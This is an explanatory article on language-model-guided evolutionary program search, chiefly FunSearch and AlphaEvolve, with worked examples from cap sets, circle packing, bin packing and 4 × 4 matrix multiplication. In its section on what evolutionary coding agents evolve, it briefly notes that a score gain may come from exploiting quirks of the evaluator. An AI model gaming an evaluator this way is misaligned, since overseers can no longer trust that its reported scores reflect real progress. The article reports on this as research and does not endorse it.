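# Language-model-guided evolutionary search: reaching goals by variation and selection without foresight

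## Evolutionary search with a language model, and the question of foresight

Language-model-guided evolutionary search solves problems by using a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and an automatic test to select which rewrites to build on. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. In each round, the system takes a program from its store, shows it to the model, and asks for a changed version. It then runs the new program, scores the result, and stores the program with its score. Programs with high scores have a better chance of being the starting point for the next round. Researchers run the loop for anywhere from a hundred rounds to a few million.

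Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the white paper that introduced it, gives the loop in six lines of pseudocode. The loop draws a program to edit and a few others as inspiration, builds a prompt, gets an edit from the model, applies the edit, runs the result, and stores it. None of these steps estimates where an edit might lead several rounds later.

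*OpenEvolve* (2025), an article about an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, describes an example run on a geometry puzzle. The task is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The first program put a large circle in the middle with two rings of circles around it, for a sum of about 1.87. By generation 10 the search had found a hexagonal pattern with a sum of 2.18, and by generation 100 a staggered grid with a sum of 2.32. The last program used a numerical optimizer from a standard software library to adjust all the circles together, increasing the sum while keeping them from overlapping. It reached 2.634, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve.

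In that run the language model was the *proposer*, the source of new variants. The *evaluator* is the program that runs each candidate and returns its *score*, here the sum of the radii, which biologists would call fitness. The *population* is the set of stored candidates from which new ones are made. The *search space* is the set of all candidates that the set-up allows, and people narrow it by writing a *skeleton*, fixed code around the part that the model may change. The final arrangement of circles is a *construction*, an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. A valid packing with a sum of 2.634 proves that the best possible sum is at least 2.634, however the packing was found.

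A population can be as small as one. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a loop that fits in a single Python script, keeps one champion program and makes one model call per round. At a cost of $28, the loop broke ten of the records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings. This is close to what programmers call *hill climbing*, which keeps one candidate and replaces it only with one that scores at least as well.

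The method depends on solutions being easier to check than to find. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues), which introduced AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, describes many problems as "easy to evaluate" yet "hard to solve". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangle and no closed circuit of four links. A computer can quickly check a proposed network by going through its 19,600 triples and 230,300 quadruples of points. Finding the best network by going through all the candidates is hopeless, because 50 points allow 1,225 possible links and therefore 2^1225 different networks, a number with 369 digits.

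Computer scientists call a large family of such problems NP-complete. The number of steps needed to check a proposed answer grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, but most experts believe that no method can find an answer in polynomially many steps. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the system for this family in particular. The loop cannot select among candidates without an automatic check, so Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that need experiments by hand.

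An older method would search for the network directly, starting with random links, adding or removing one at a time, keeping each change that helps, and stopping when no single change does. Georgiev and colleagues explain why it can work better to vary *programs that generate networks* instead. Calling a language model takes vastly more computation than changing a link, so the loop can test far fewer candidates. But many of the best objects have short descriptions as code, while the many mediocre networks on which a direct search gets stuck may have none. Searching among programs therefore biases the search towards simple, structured answers before any scoring starts.

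### From random mutations to language models

Alan Turing had the basic idea in 1948, when he wrote in a report on machine intelligence of a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion. Langdon records this in a bibliography of genetic programming, the field that later took up the idea. In 1981 Richard Forsyth evolved small programs that classified crime-scene evidence for the UK Home Office, and from the late 1980s John Koza made the method widely known.

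Genetic programming usually treats a program as a tree of operations. A mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, and a crossover swaps branches between two parents. People write these rules by hand, and the rules take no account of what the program is for. Even so, in 2010 Koza listed 77 results that were competitive with human work. But finding a very good program usually took dozens or hundreds of runs, and the method scaled badly to larger programs.

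*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the difficulty of evolving programs to the mutations. A small change to code often changes what the program does altogether, whereas a small change to a weight in a neural network tends to change its behaviour only a little. Programmers get around this by making several matching changes at once. Lehman and colleagues therefore made the mutations with a language model trained on edits from GitHub, the public code archive, so that its changes resembled those of programmers.

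The researchers compared the language model with conventional random mutation on repairing a short program that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd or even. They introduced up to five bugs, four misnamed variables and one change to the arithmetic, and tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts at the five-bug version. The language model could repair all five, and its success rate dropped noticeably only when the arithmetic bug was added. The test somewhat favours the model, because programmers correct misnamed variables on GitHub every day. The result therefore shows that the model had learned how people repair code, but not how well it would do on problems that people had not already worked on. A second experiment partly addressed that question.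 The search started from one mediocre hand-made design and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated two-dimensional walking robots, a domain that the model had not encountered in training.

In 2023, FunSearch applied this approach to open mathematical problems. By evolving one short function, it found, among other results, a cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) larger than any known in its dimension. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve extended the approach from single functions to whole programs. One of its first results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with fewer multiplications than the record that had stood for 56 years.

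Outsiders quickly caught up with AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve appeared in the same month. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), released in September, presented an open system from the company Sakana AI that passed AlphaEvolve's total on the 26 circles after 150 candidate programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. Part of the reduction comes from a filter that compares each proposed program with those already in the population and can discard near-copies before running them. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

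Mathematicians have since used the open versions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to construct grids of zeros and ones that hold as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern. AlphaEvolve itself is now a commercial product, which Google opened to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026).

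### Predicting first or trying first

Planning is one of two ways to reach a good result. A planner predicts the consequences of its options before choosing one. For example, a traveller with a noon flight reads the timetable, sees that the ten o'clock bus would arrive too late, and takes the nine o'clock bus. The traveller can rule out the later bus without anyone having to take it and miss a flight.

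A selection process tries things and keeps what worked. Suppose a baker changes one quantity in a bread recipe each week by rolling a die, bakes the loaf, and adopts the new recipe only if the household likes it better than the old one. After a year the bread may be much better, though at no point could anyone have said where the recipe was heading. It improves through *cumulative selection*, in which each success is kept and the next change starts from it. The process produces many bad loaves, because the baker finds out that a change is bad only by baking it. The baker would also struggle to find two changes that improve the loaf together but spoil it separately, because the household would reject the first before the baker tried the second. A planner who understood dough could accept one worse loaf in order to make a better one next.

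Bakers rarely change a recipe at random. Most let the dough rise longer because they expect a lighter loaf, and they still taste the result. They use prediction to choose what to try and selection to choose what to keep, and it is hard to tell from the finished bread alone how much each contributed. The same is true of evolutionary search with a language model. Its outer loop selects on scores that already exist, but its mutations are "not random character flips", as Georgiev and colleagues stress. To produce them, the model draws on the logic of the parent program and any advice the user has written into the prompt.

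Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tried to separate the two by experiment, using an agent that had to follow the scientific method. Before each change, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, and after the test it compared the result with the prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the agent's program averaged 0.842, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool.

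Smith then ran a preregistered experiment with ten versions of the loop to find out which parts of the procedure had produced that result. Seven of the ten failed to beat *independent sampling*, drawing fresh programs from the same model with the same prompt and keeping the best. The full procedure, including predictions, did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as much text. Smith concludes that such research amounts to sampling, selecting and remixing what training had already put into the model, and that relying on populations and outside scoring, as AlphaEvolve and similar systems do, was the right design choice.

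For this task, that is fair evidence that *written* predictions did not cause the success. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the model before it writes any code. If the model learned during training which changes tend to help, much of the prediction happened then, and independent sampling benefits from it as much as any loop does. The same numbers are also hard to explain by cumulative selection, because independent samples don't build on earlier candidates.

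The 26-circle problem shows how hard the question of foresight can be to settle, even for a single run. The largest jump in score, from 2.32 to 2.634, came from a program that used a numerical optimizer to place the circles. The language model could write that code because such optimizers are common in the code models learn from. For the second phase of the run, the person in charge had also rewritten the model's standing instructions to suggest optimization techniques. The evolutionary loop's contribution was to keep the program because it scored higher.

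Other runs combine the same three ingredients in different amounts. Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that are themselves search procedures. Each program has a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and may try millions of constructions before passing the best one to the evaluator. Reports differ widely on how much people contribute. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts worked for many months to discover which constraints and scoring would steer it towards valid solutions. Much of this guidance has to come before a run starts because, according to *EvoMaestro* (2026), most existing systems offer little support for steering a run in progress.

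A final score cannot separate these contributions. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, point out that the same gain may come from a new algorithm, retuning the numbers in an old one, recombining ideas the model had already learned, or exploiting quirks of the evaluator. Finding out which requires examining the individual steps of the search.

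When a loop of this kind reaches a goal that experts had failed to reach, it may have done so without foresight, or the foresight may have come from the language model, the evolved program, or the people who chose the problem, the skeleton and the score. Which of these is true matters beyond mathematics, because one view in AI safety holds that an AI system must be able to plan to be dangerous.

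## FunSearch: evolving a short function

FunSearch is the easiest of these systems to analyze because the search rewrites only a single function of at most a few dozen lines. People write the evaluator and the skeleton. Google DeepMind and researchers at two universities published the system in December 2023. For their main test, Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose the cap set problem, which the mathematician Terence Tao once called "perhaps my favourite open question".

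### Cap sets and the greedy rule

The cap set problem concerns strings of n digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Mathematicians call each string a vector and n the dimension. Three different vectors form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all equal or all different. In two dimensions, 00, 01 and 02 form a line, and so do 01, 12 and 20. A *cap set* is a set of vectors that contains no line. The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension.

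The largest cap sets in two to six dimensions contain 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 vectors. Nobody knows the exact maximum for any higher dimension. The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 vectors and more than seven million lines, so trying every possible set is infeasible.

FunSearch instead builds each set with a fixed, human-written greedy program called the skeleton. The skeleton first computes a numerical priority for every vector, using a function that is the only part to evolve. It then goes through the vectors once, from highest priority to lowest, and adds each one that forms no line with two vectors already in the set. The evaluator checks the finished set and returns its size as the score.

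In *FunSearch*, Fawzi (2026), one of the system's developers, calls the choice of a good skeleton crucial. The greedy rule guarantees a valid cap set however poor the priority function is, so the model cannot waste attempts on sets that contain lines. But the rule never removes a vector or checks how many later vectors an addition will block. If a large cap set requires passing over a valid vector early on, the priority function has to rank that vector lower.

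The search starts from a function that returns 0 for every vector. All vectors then tie, and the published code goes through them in descending order. In two dimensions the order is 22, 21, 20, 12, 11, 10, 02, 01, 00. The rule adds 22 and 21, skips 20 because it would complete a line with them, and adds 12 and 11. It skips the rest because each would also complete a line: 10 with 12 and 11, 02 with 22 and 12, 01 with 21 and 11, and 00 with 22 and 11. The result is the four vectors without a 0, and four is the largest possible size.

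The same thing happens in every dimension. Three different vectors that contain only 1s and 2s cannot form a line, because they differ at some position, and a line would need a 0 there. Any vector with at least one 0 does form a line with two others, made by changing all its 0s to 1s and by changing them all to 2s. Those two vectors come earlier in the list, so the rule has already added them, and it skips the vector with the 0. The final set therefore contains all 2^n vectors made up of only 1s and 2s, or 256 vectors in eight dimensions.

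Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch (2025), in *Greedy capsets*, give essentially the same argument for the digits 0 and 1. They also tried a greedy rule that works in reverse, starting with all the vectors and repeatedly removing one that lies on the most remaining lines. They expected large cap sets, but the rule always ended with 2^n vectors, and they proved that it must.

A better priority function can produce a larger set. In three dimensions, the constant function gives 8 vectors, one short of the maximum. Suppose the function instead returns 1 whenever the last digit equals the remainder when the sum of the squares of the first two is divided by 3, and 0 otherwise. Nine vectors satisfy that equation, and they contain no line. The rule adds all nine first and reaches the maximum.

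### How the search produces new functions

FunSearch begins each round by drawing two priority functions from its population to build a prompt. It names the lower-scoring one priority_v0 and the higher-scoring one priority_v1, and places them in that order above the header of an empty function, priority_v2. A model that has learned to continue code will usually write a body that fits the series, so the layout works as a request for a better version. The model can also combine ideas from the two parents.

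The model was Codey, a Google model for writing code. Its weights did not change during a run, so anything the run accumulated was stored in the population and reached the model only through the two functions in the prompt. The team preferred a fast model to a better but slower one because their results took about a million samples. A typical run used 15 processes to draw samples and 150 to score them.

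FunSearch discards any function that crashes, runs out of time or memory, or produces an invalid result. It stores the others on islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately. Both parents in a prompt come from the same island, and the new function joins them there. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best score and empties the lower-scoring half. It restarts each one with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. This gives promising islands more time and clears out those whose functions have become hard to improve.

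Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same scores on all inputs. The chance of drawing from a group with score s is proportional to e^(s/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A group 10 points ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent at a temperature of 10, and about 22,000 times as likely at a temperature of 1. The temperature falls steadily as the island fills up, then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between trying many kinds of program and concentrating on the best. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

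As in AlphaEvolve, none of these rules uses an estimate of how good a program could become after further edits, so the next reset may delete a mediocre function that is two edits away from a record.

### From 256 to 512

FunSearch matched the size of the largest known cap sets in three to seven dimensions. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 elements and was built from a complicated combination of lower-dimensional cap sets, but FunSearch found one with 512.

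The evolved function checks where a vector's 0s are and whether certain digits match. It compares the second digit with the eighth, the third with the seventh and the fourth with the sixth. The code is a convoluted series of multiplications by 0.5 and 1.5, but you can follow its effect by calculating the priorities.

The highest priorities, all 255 or more, go to the 128 vectors without a 0 in which at least two of the three pairs match. These are half of the set that the constant function would have built. The next priority, 192, goes to the 16 vectors that have four nonzero digits followed by four 0s. The greedy rule adds all of these as well, and they block the other 128 vectors without a 0, in which at most one pair matches. Swapping the 1s and 2s in the last four digits of such a vector reverses which pairs match, because each pair has one digit in each half. The new vector therefore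 has at least two matching pairs and is already in the set. The old vector, the new one and the vector with the same first four digits followed by 0s form a line.

The function thus leaves out half of the obvious solution, which makes room in the set for 384 vectors that contain 0s. The constant function allowed none. A person might have planned this exchange, but the search only had to find a function that made it and keep that function because of its score.

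Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the code by hand into an explicit recipe with four groups of 128 vectors. They noticed a strong resemblance to the Hill cap, the best cap set in six dimensions. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, has since explained the connection. Holden's method applies to a cap set that stays the same when the 1s and 2s are swapped at two chosen positions. It replaces those two positions with four, turning a set of s vectors, c of which have 0s at both positions, into a cap set of 4(s + c) vectors. The Hill cap has 112 vectors, 16 of them with 0s at both positions, so the new set has 4 × (112 + 16) = 512 vectors. It is the same as FunSearch's set, up to a change of coordinates.

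A short derivation leads from a classical object to the record set, but mathematicians had not found that derivation by 2023. FunSearch reached the same set starting from a constant function, without instructions for combining smaller cap sets. Holden still gives 512 as the best known size in eight dimensions, and raised the record in nine dimensions from 1,082 to 1,104 with a set of three layers, two of which are copies of the FunSearch set.

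### The growth rate, and a symmetry that people noticed

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n than about its size in any one dimension. Its size grows roughly as C^n, where the constant C is called the *capacity*. The vectors that use only two of the three digits form a cap set of size 2^n, so C is at least 2, and a theorem from 2017 shows that C is at most about 2.755. Writing every vector of one cap set in front of every vector of another gives a new cap set, whose size is the product of the two original sizes. A single cap set of size c^n in dimension n therefore proves that C is at least c.

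The 512 set does not improve the bound by this measure, because the eighth root of 512 is 2.181 and the sixth root of 112 is already 2.196. Better bounds come from joining small cap sets more efficiently, using a recipe called an *admissible set*. This is a set of vectors of length n with exactly w nonzero digits, no two of which have their 0s in the same places. Any three of them must also have a position where their digits, in some order, are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2. The set is full if it has one vector for every possible placement of the 0s. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) had used a construction of this kind to raise the bound to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades.

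FunSearch evolved a priority function for building admissible sets greedily and found a full set of 792 vectors for length 12 with 7 nonzero digits. That raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the function, they saw that it repeatedly compared each digit with the digits four and eight places before it, so that the twelve positions fell into four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the three digits within any group left the set unchanged.

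They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. This ruled out most admissible sets but shrank the search space enough for FunSearch to handle longer vectors. It found a full set for length 15 with 10 nonzero digits, which gave a bound of 2.2194. For length 24 with 17 nonzero digits, it found 237,984 of a possible 346,104 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

More than four fifths of the total gain, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, came after people had changed the search space. They had predicted from one example that symmetric sets would also exist at greater lengths, which is ordinary mathematical foresight. But the example came from a search that nobody had directed toward symmetry. Fewer than 1% of the full sets for length 12 are symmetric, yet all three of the unrestricted runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. Symmetric sets take less code to describe, and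 Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the result to the preference for short programs and to the model's tendency to write code like people's.

The team also tried a conventional solver, which searches for the vectors directly, running 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver reached only length 9 on its own, and length 11 with constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand.

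The search's reliability varied greatly with the problem. All 15 runs on admissible sets beat the old bound on the capacity, but only 4 of 140 runs in eight dimensions found a cap set of size 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues generated about two million programs to find the full set for length 15. They estimate that an experiment of that size takes two days, uses 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity and costs $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud. If each run in eight dimensions cost as much, all 140 would have cost $112,000 to $196,000.

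Others have since beaten the capacity bound several times. In *X-evolve*, Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached 2.2203 and also matched the 512-element set, with up to a hundred times fewer model calls than earlier methods. The model writes a program with adjustable parts, and a conventional search tries combinations of settings. The program that produced their record represents about 10^15 variants. They also added a hint to the prompt that the score depends on mirrored and neighbouring digits, and report that this helped greatly. FunSearch's function for eight dimensions compares mirrored digits.

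In June 2026 the record bound was still 2.2203. That month Hametner and Tyrrell proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) that no single cap set can give the best possible bound through products alone, because some cap set in a higher dimension always gives a better one. Their proof improves the record only in the 452nd decimal place.

Larger gains soon followed. Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175, and in November Lu (2026) proved a bound of 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. Lu's improvement on FunSearch's bound is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement on Tyrrell's. Earlier constructions joined pieces that contained no lines. Lu allows lines in the pieces and uses a recursive construction to keep them out of the whole set. FunSearch and X-evolve could not have found this construction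 by searching longer, because both searched for better admissible sets within the older framework.

FunSearch also improved a bound in information theory. In this problem, 11 symbols are arranged in a ring, and a noisy channel can turn each symbol into its neighbour. The task is to find as many four-symbol words as possible such that the receiver can never confuse two of them. FunSearch raised the record from 748 words to 754.

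### Packing bins

The last main test was a practical problem, *online bin packing*. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. The usual rules are first fit, which picks the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which picks the bin where the item will leave the least space. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that ranks the bins.

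Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the number needed. They evolved one rule for OR, a standard collection of problems in which all item sizes within a range are equally likely, and another for item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in scheduling problems. The OR datasets, OR1 to OR4, contain progressively more items.

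| Test set | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

First fit did worse than best fit on every set. In a separate series of ten Weibull runs, every run produced a rule that beat both.

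Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the rules succeed. In the OR sets, bins hold 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. Suppose an item of 60 arrives, and the open bins have 75 and 90 units left. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which is too small for any later item. The evolved rule puts it in the second and leaves 30. It uses the tightest bin only if the gap will be very small, and otherwise requires a gap of more than 21 units.

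The rule makes looser fits early that allow better fits later, as a planner might, but without predicting the items to come. The evaluator counted bins only after whole sequences of items, so selection favoured rules that used fewer bins by the end, even if their early fits were looser. On sequences of fewer than 90 items, the later fits don't make up for the early ones, and the rule does worse on average than best fit.

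A rule's performance also depends on which items the evaluator used. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested three FunSearch rules, two rules from a similar system and five traditional ones on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall. One of the FunSearch rules for the OR sets came second, and another came eighth despite winning outright on one collection. The FunSearch rule for Weibull sizes came last, with almost 20 times as many excess bins as best fit, and had the best result on only one problem. But it again beat best fit by a wide margin on sizes like those in its training. The evaluator had scored it on only one distribution of sizes, so selection did not favour a rule that would work on others.

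Herrmann and Pallez dispute two further claims. One, made by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, is that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, meaning that people can read and learn from them. This is true of the admissible sets, where reading the code revealed the symmetry. But Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find out what the Weibull rule does. One of its lines subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. In effect, the rule avoids gaps of less than about 20 units, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code.

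The other claim was that FunSearch had made discoveries on established open problems. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on online packing with these particular distributions, so the evolved rules had beaten only general-purpose methods. They then wrote a simple rule whose two adjustable numbers are the largest gap that counts as tight and the smallest gap to leave otherwise. Tuned to each distribution in a few minutes on a laptop, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than the evolved rule on the OR type of problem and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull type. This makes bin packing much weaker evidence of the method's power than cap sets, where FunSearch beat a record that specialists had tried to raise. Herrmann and Pallez concede that already knowing a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them.

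## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs

FunSearch could change only the one function that people had left open for it. If a problem needed a different greedy rule, somebody had to write a new skeleton. AlphaEvolve can rewrite far more of the program, including the part that does the searching. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems along these lines:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
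| Code that evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | Results improve with stronger models |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, scores, instructions, background |
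| Scores | One | One or several |

### How a round works

The user puts special comment lines around each piece of code that may change. The rest of the code is the skeleton. The marked code has to run from the start, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant.

Each prompt includes the scores of the programs in it, and users can add equations, code or entire papers. AlphaEvolve can also ask the language model to write extra instructions for the prompt, and it evolves these in a separate database.

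Novikov and colleagues illustrate a round with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an older version with an accuracy of 79.6% and the current version with 86.2%. The model first writes a few sentences explaining why a larger network, with a standard safeguard against overfitting, should do better on new images. It then lists its edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the current code and gives the replacement, so the model can change a few lines of a long file without copying out the rest. The reasoning is a prediction, but only about the next program, and it doesn't affect selection, which depends on the edited program's score.

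AlphaEvolve uses two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and produces many candidates, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produces a better one. Georgiev and colleagues tested a similar trade-off between a strong model and a cheaper one that cost about 15 times less per unit of text read and 30 times less per unit written. On a simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's suggestions add variety, even though they are worse on average.

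Scoring a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can try a new program on small, easy tests first and move on to harder ones only if the program does well enough. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suspect that programs that excel by different measures work in different ways, which gives the model more varied examples.

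The population combines islands, as in FunSearch, with an idea from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind. If program length is one of the features, for example, a short program competes only with other short ones and can survive even when a long program scores higher.

The drop from millions of candidates to thousands is partly due to better models and fuller prompts. But the amount of searching fell by less than this, because many of AlphaEvolve's candidates are themselves search programs, including the one that produced its best-known result.

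### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method multiplies sums and differences of entries, chosen so that the unwanted products cancel. For example, the top right entry of the answer is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method gets it by adding a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, which cancels the a₁₁b₂₂ terms. This entry still takes two multiplications, but each of the two products is also used in another entry.

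Strassen's method still works if the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices this way takes seven block multiplications of seven multiplications each, or 49 in total.

To search for something better, mathematicians restate the problem as a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. The table for 4 × 4 matrices has one cell for every combination of an entry of the first matrix, an entry of the second and an entry of the answer, which makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. It has a 1 in the 64 cells where the product of the two input entries is added into the output entry, and a 0 in every other cell.

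Three lists of 16 numbers describe any single multiplication of Strassen's type. The list u gives the amount of each entry of the first matrix in the left factor, v does the same for the second matrix and the right factor, and w gives the amount of the product to add to each entry of the answer. Multiplying the lists together, so that cell (i, j, k) contains uᵢvⱼwₖ, fills a table of the same shape. Mathematicians call this a tensor of rank one. An algorithm with R multiplications is correct exactly when its R tables add up to the target table T:

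Tᵢⱼₖ = u⁽¹⁾ᵢv⁽¹⁾ⱼw⁽¹⁾ₖ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ᵢv⁽ᴿ⁾ⱼw⁽ᴿ⁾ₖ for every i, j and k.

The smallest R for which this is possible is the *rank* of T. Finding an algorithm with 48 multiplications means choosing 2,304 numbers (48 × 3 × 16) that satisfy 4,096 equations. Nobody knows the rank even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best known algorithm uses 23 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for these numbers, rather than the numbers themselves. The program uses gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. The starting version filled the lists with random numbers, then repeatedly measured how far their tables were from adding up to T and adjusted every number slightly to reduce the error. A standard optimizer called Adam set the size of each adjustment.

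The evaluator ran each candidate program from many random starting points on a chosen set of matrix sizes. It rounded the results to whole or half numbers, so that an algorithm counted only if it was exactly right. For each size, it returned the fewest multiplications any run achieved and the share of runs that achieved that number. The share is useful because the number of multiplications changes only in whole steps. If two programs both reach 49, the one that does so more often scores higher, so selection can favor it before any program reaches 48.

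The program that found 48 was the product of 15 mutations. Novikov and colleagues print a comparison of the starting program with the final one, which shows these changes:

- The random starting numbers are smaller, and the optimizer is a variant of Adam that pulls numbers towards zero.
- The program adds random noise to the numbers and to the target, and sometimes replaces numbers with random ones. The main source of noise fades away during the run.
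- A new penalty grows when numbers are far from whole or half numbers, and its maximum weight rises over the run. Another penalty discourages large numbers.
- A soft limit on the size of the numbers tightens and relaxes in cycles.
- Eleven new settings, such as the strength of the noise, each have a range of values to try.

Most of these are familiar techniques for training neural networks and will have appeared many times in a language model's training data. The penalty that favours whole and half numbers also had a source in the researchers' prompt, which asked for nearly whole numbers. The search's contribution was to find a combination that worked. The comparison does not show which of the 15 steps raised the score when the model made them, so we cannot tell from it whether the program improved steadily or passed through worse versions.

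AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It is the first method with fewer than 49 that works in ordinary arithmetic and also works when the entries are themselves matrices. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system built specifically for this problem, found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Other earlier methods with fewer than 49 require ab to equal ba, which is true for numbers but not for matrices, so they can't be used when the entries are matrices.

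A small saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a computer can split them into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, then split each block the same way, for six levels in all. Each level uses 48/49 as many multiplications as Strassen's method, so the total is about 12% lower. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. Theorists have had methods with exponents below 2.4 since the 1980s, which need fewer multiplications for very large matrices but are too cumbersome for practical use.

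The method also works for real matrices, but its steps involve complex numbers, which take more computation to multiply. In June 2025 the computer scientists Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into a 48-multiplication method whose rational coefficients avoid the need for complex numbers.

Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 38, improved it in 14 and fell short in two. The largest improvements saved three multiplications. One reduced the count from 66 to 63 for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix. Another reduced it from 93 to 90 for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 matrix, a result that also appeared in independent work at about the same time. For some sizes, results improved further when the researchers added their own ideas to the starting program. Above 5 × 5, the evolved programs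 often ran out of memory.

### The first set of mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made progress and advised on how to set them up.

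The candidates were again search programs, and each searched for a way to improve the best construction that earlier programs had found. Selection therefore at first favoured programs that made large gains from a random start, and later those that made fine adjustments. The final construction often came from a series of programs, none of which could have produced it alone.

One of the new results concerns the *kissing number* of a space, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The true maximum could be much higher, since mathematicians have proved only that it is at most 868.

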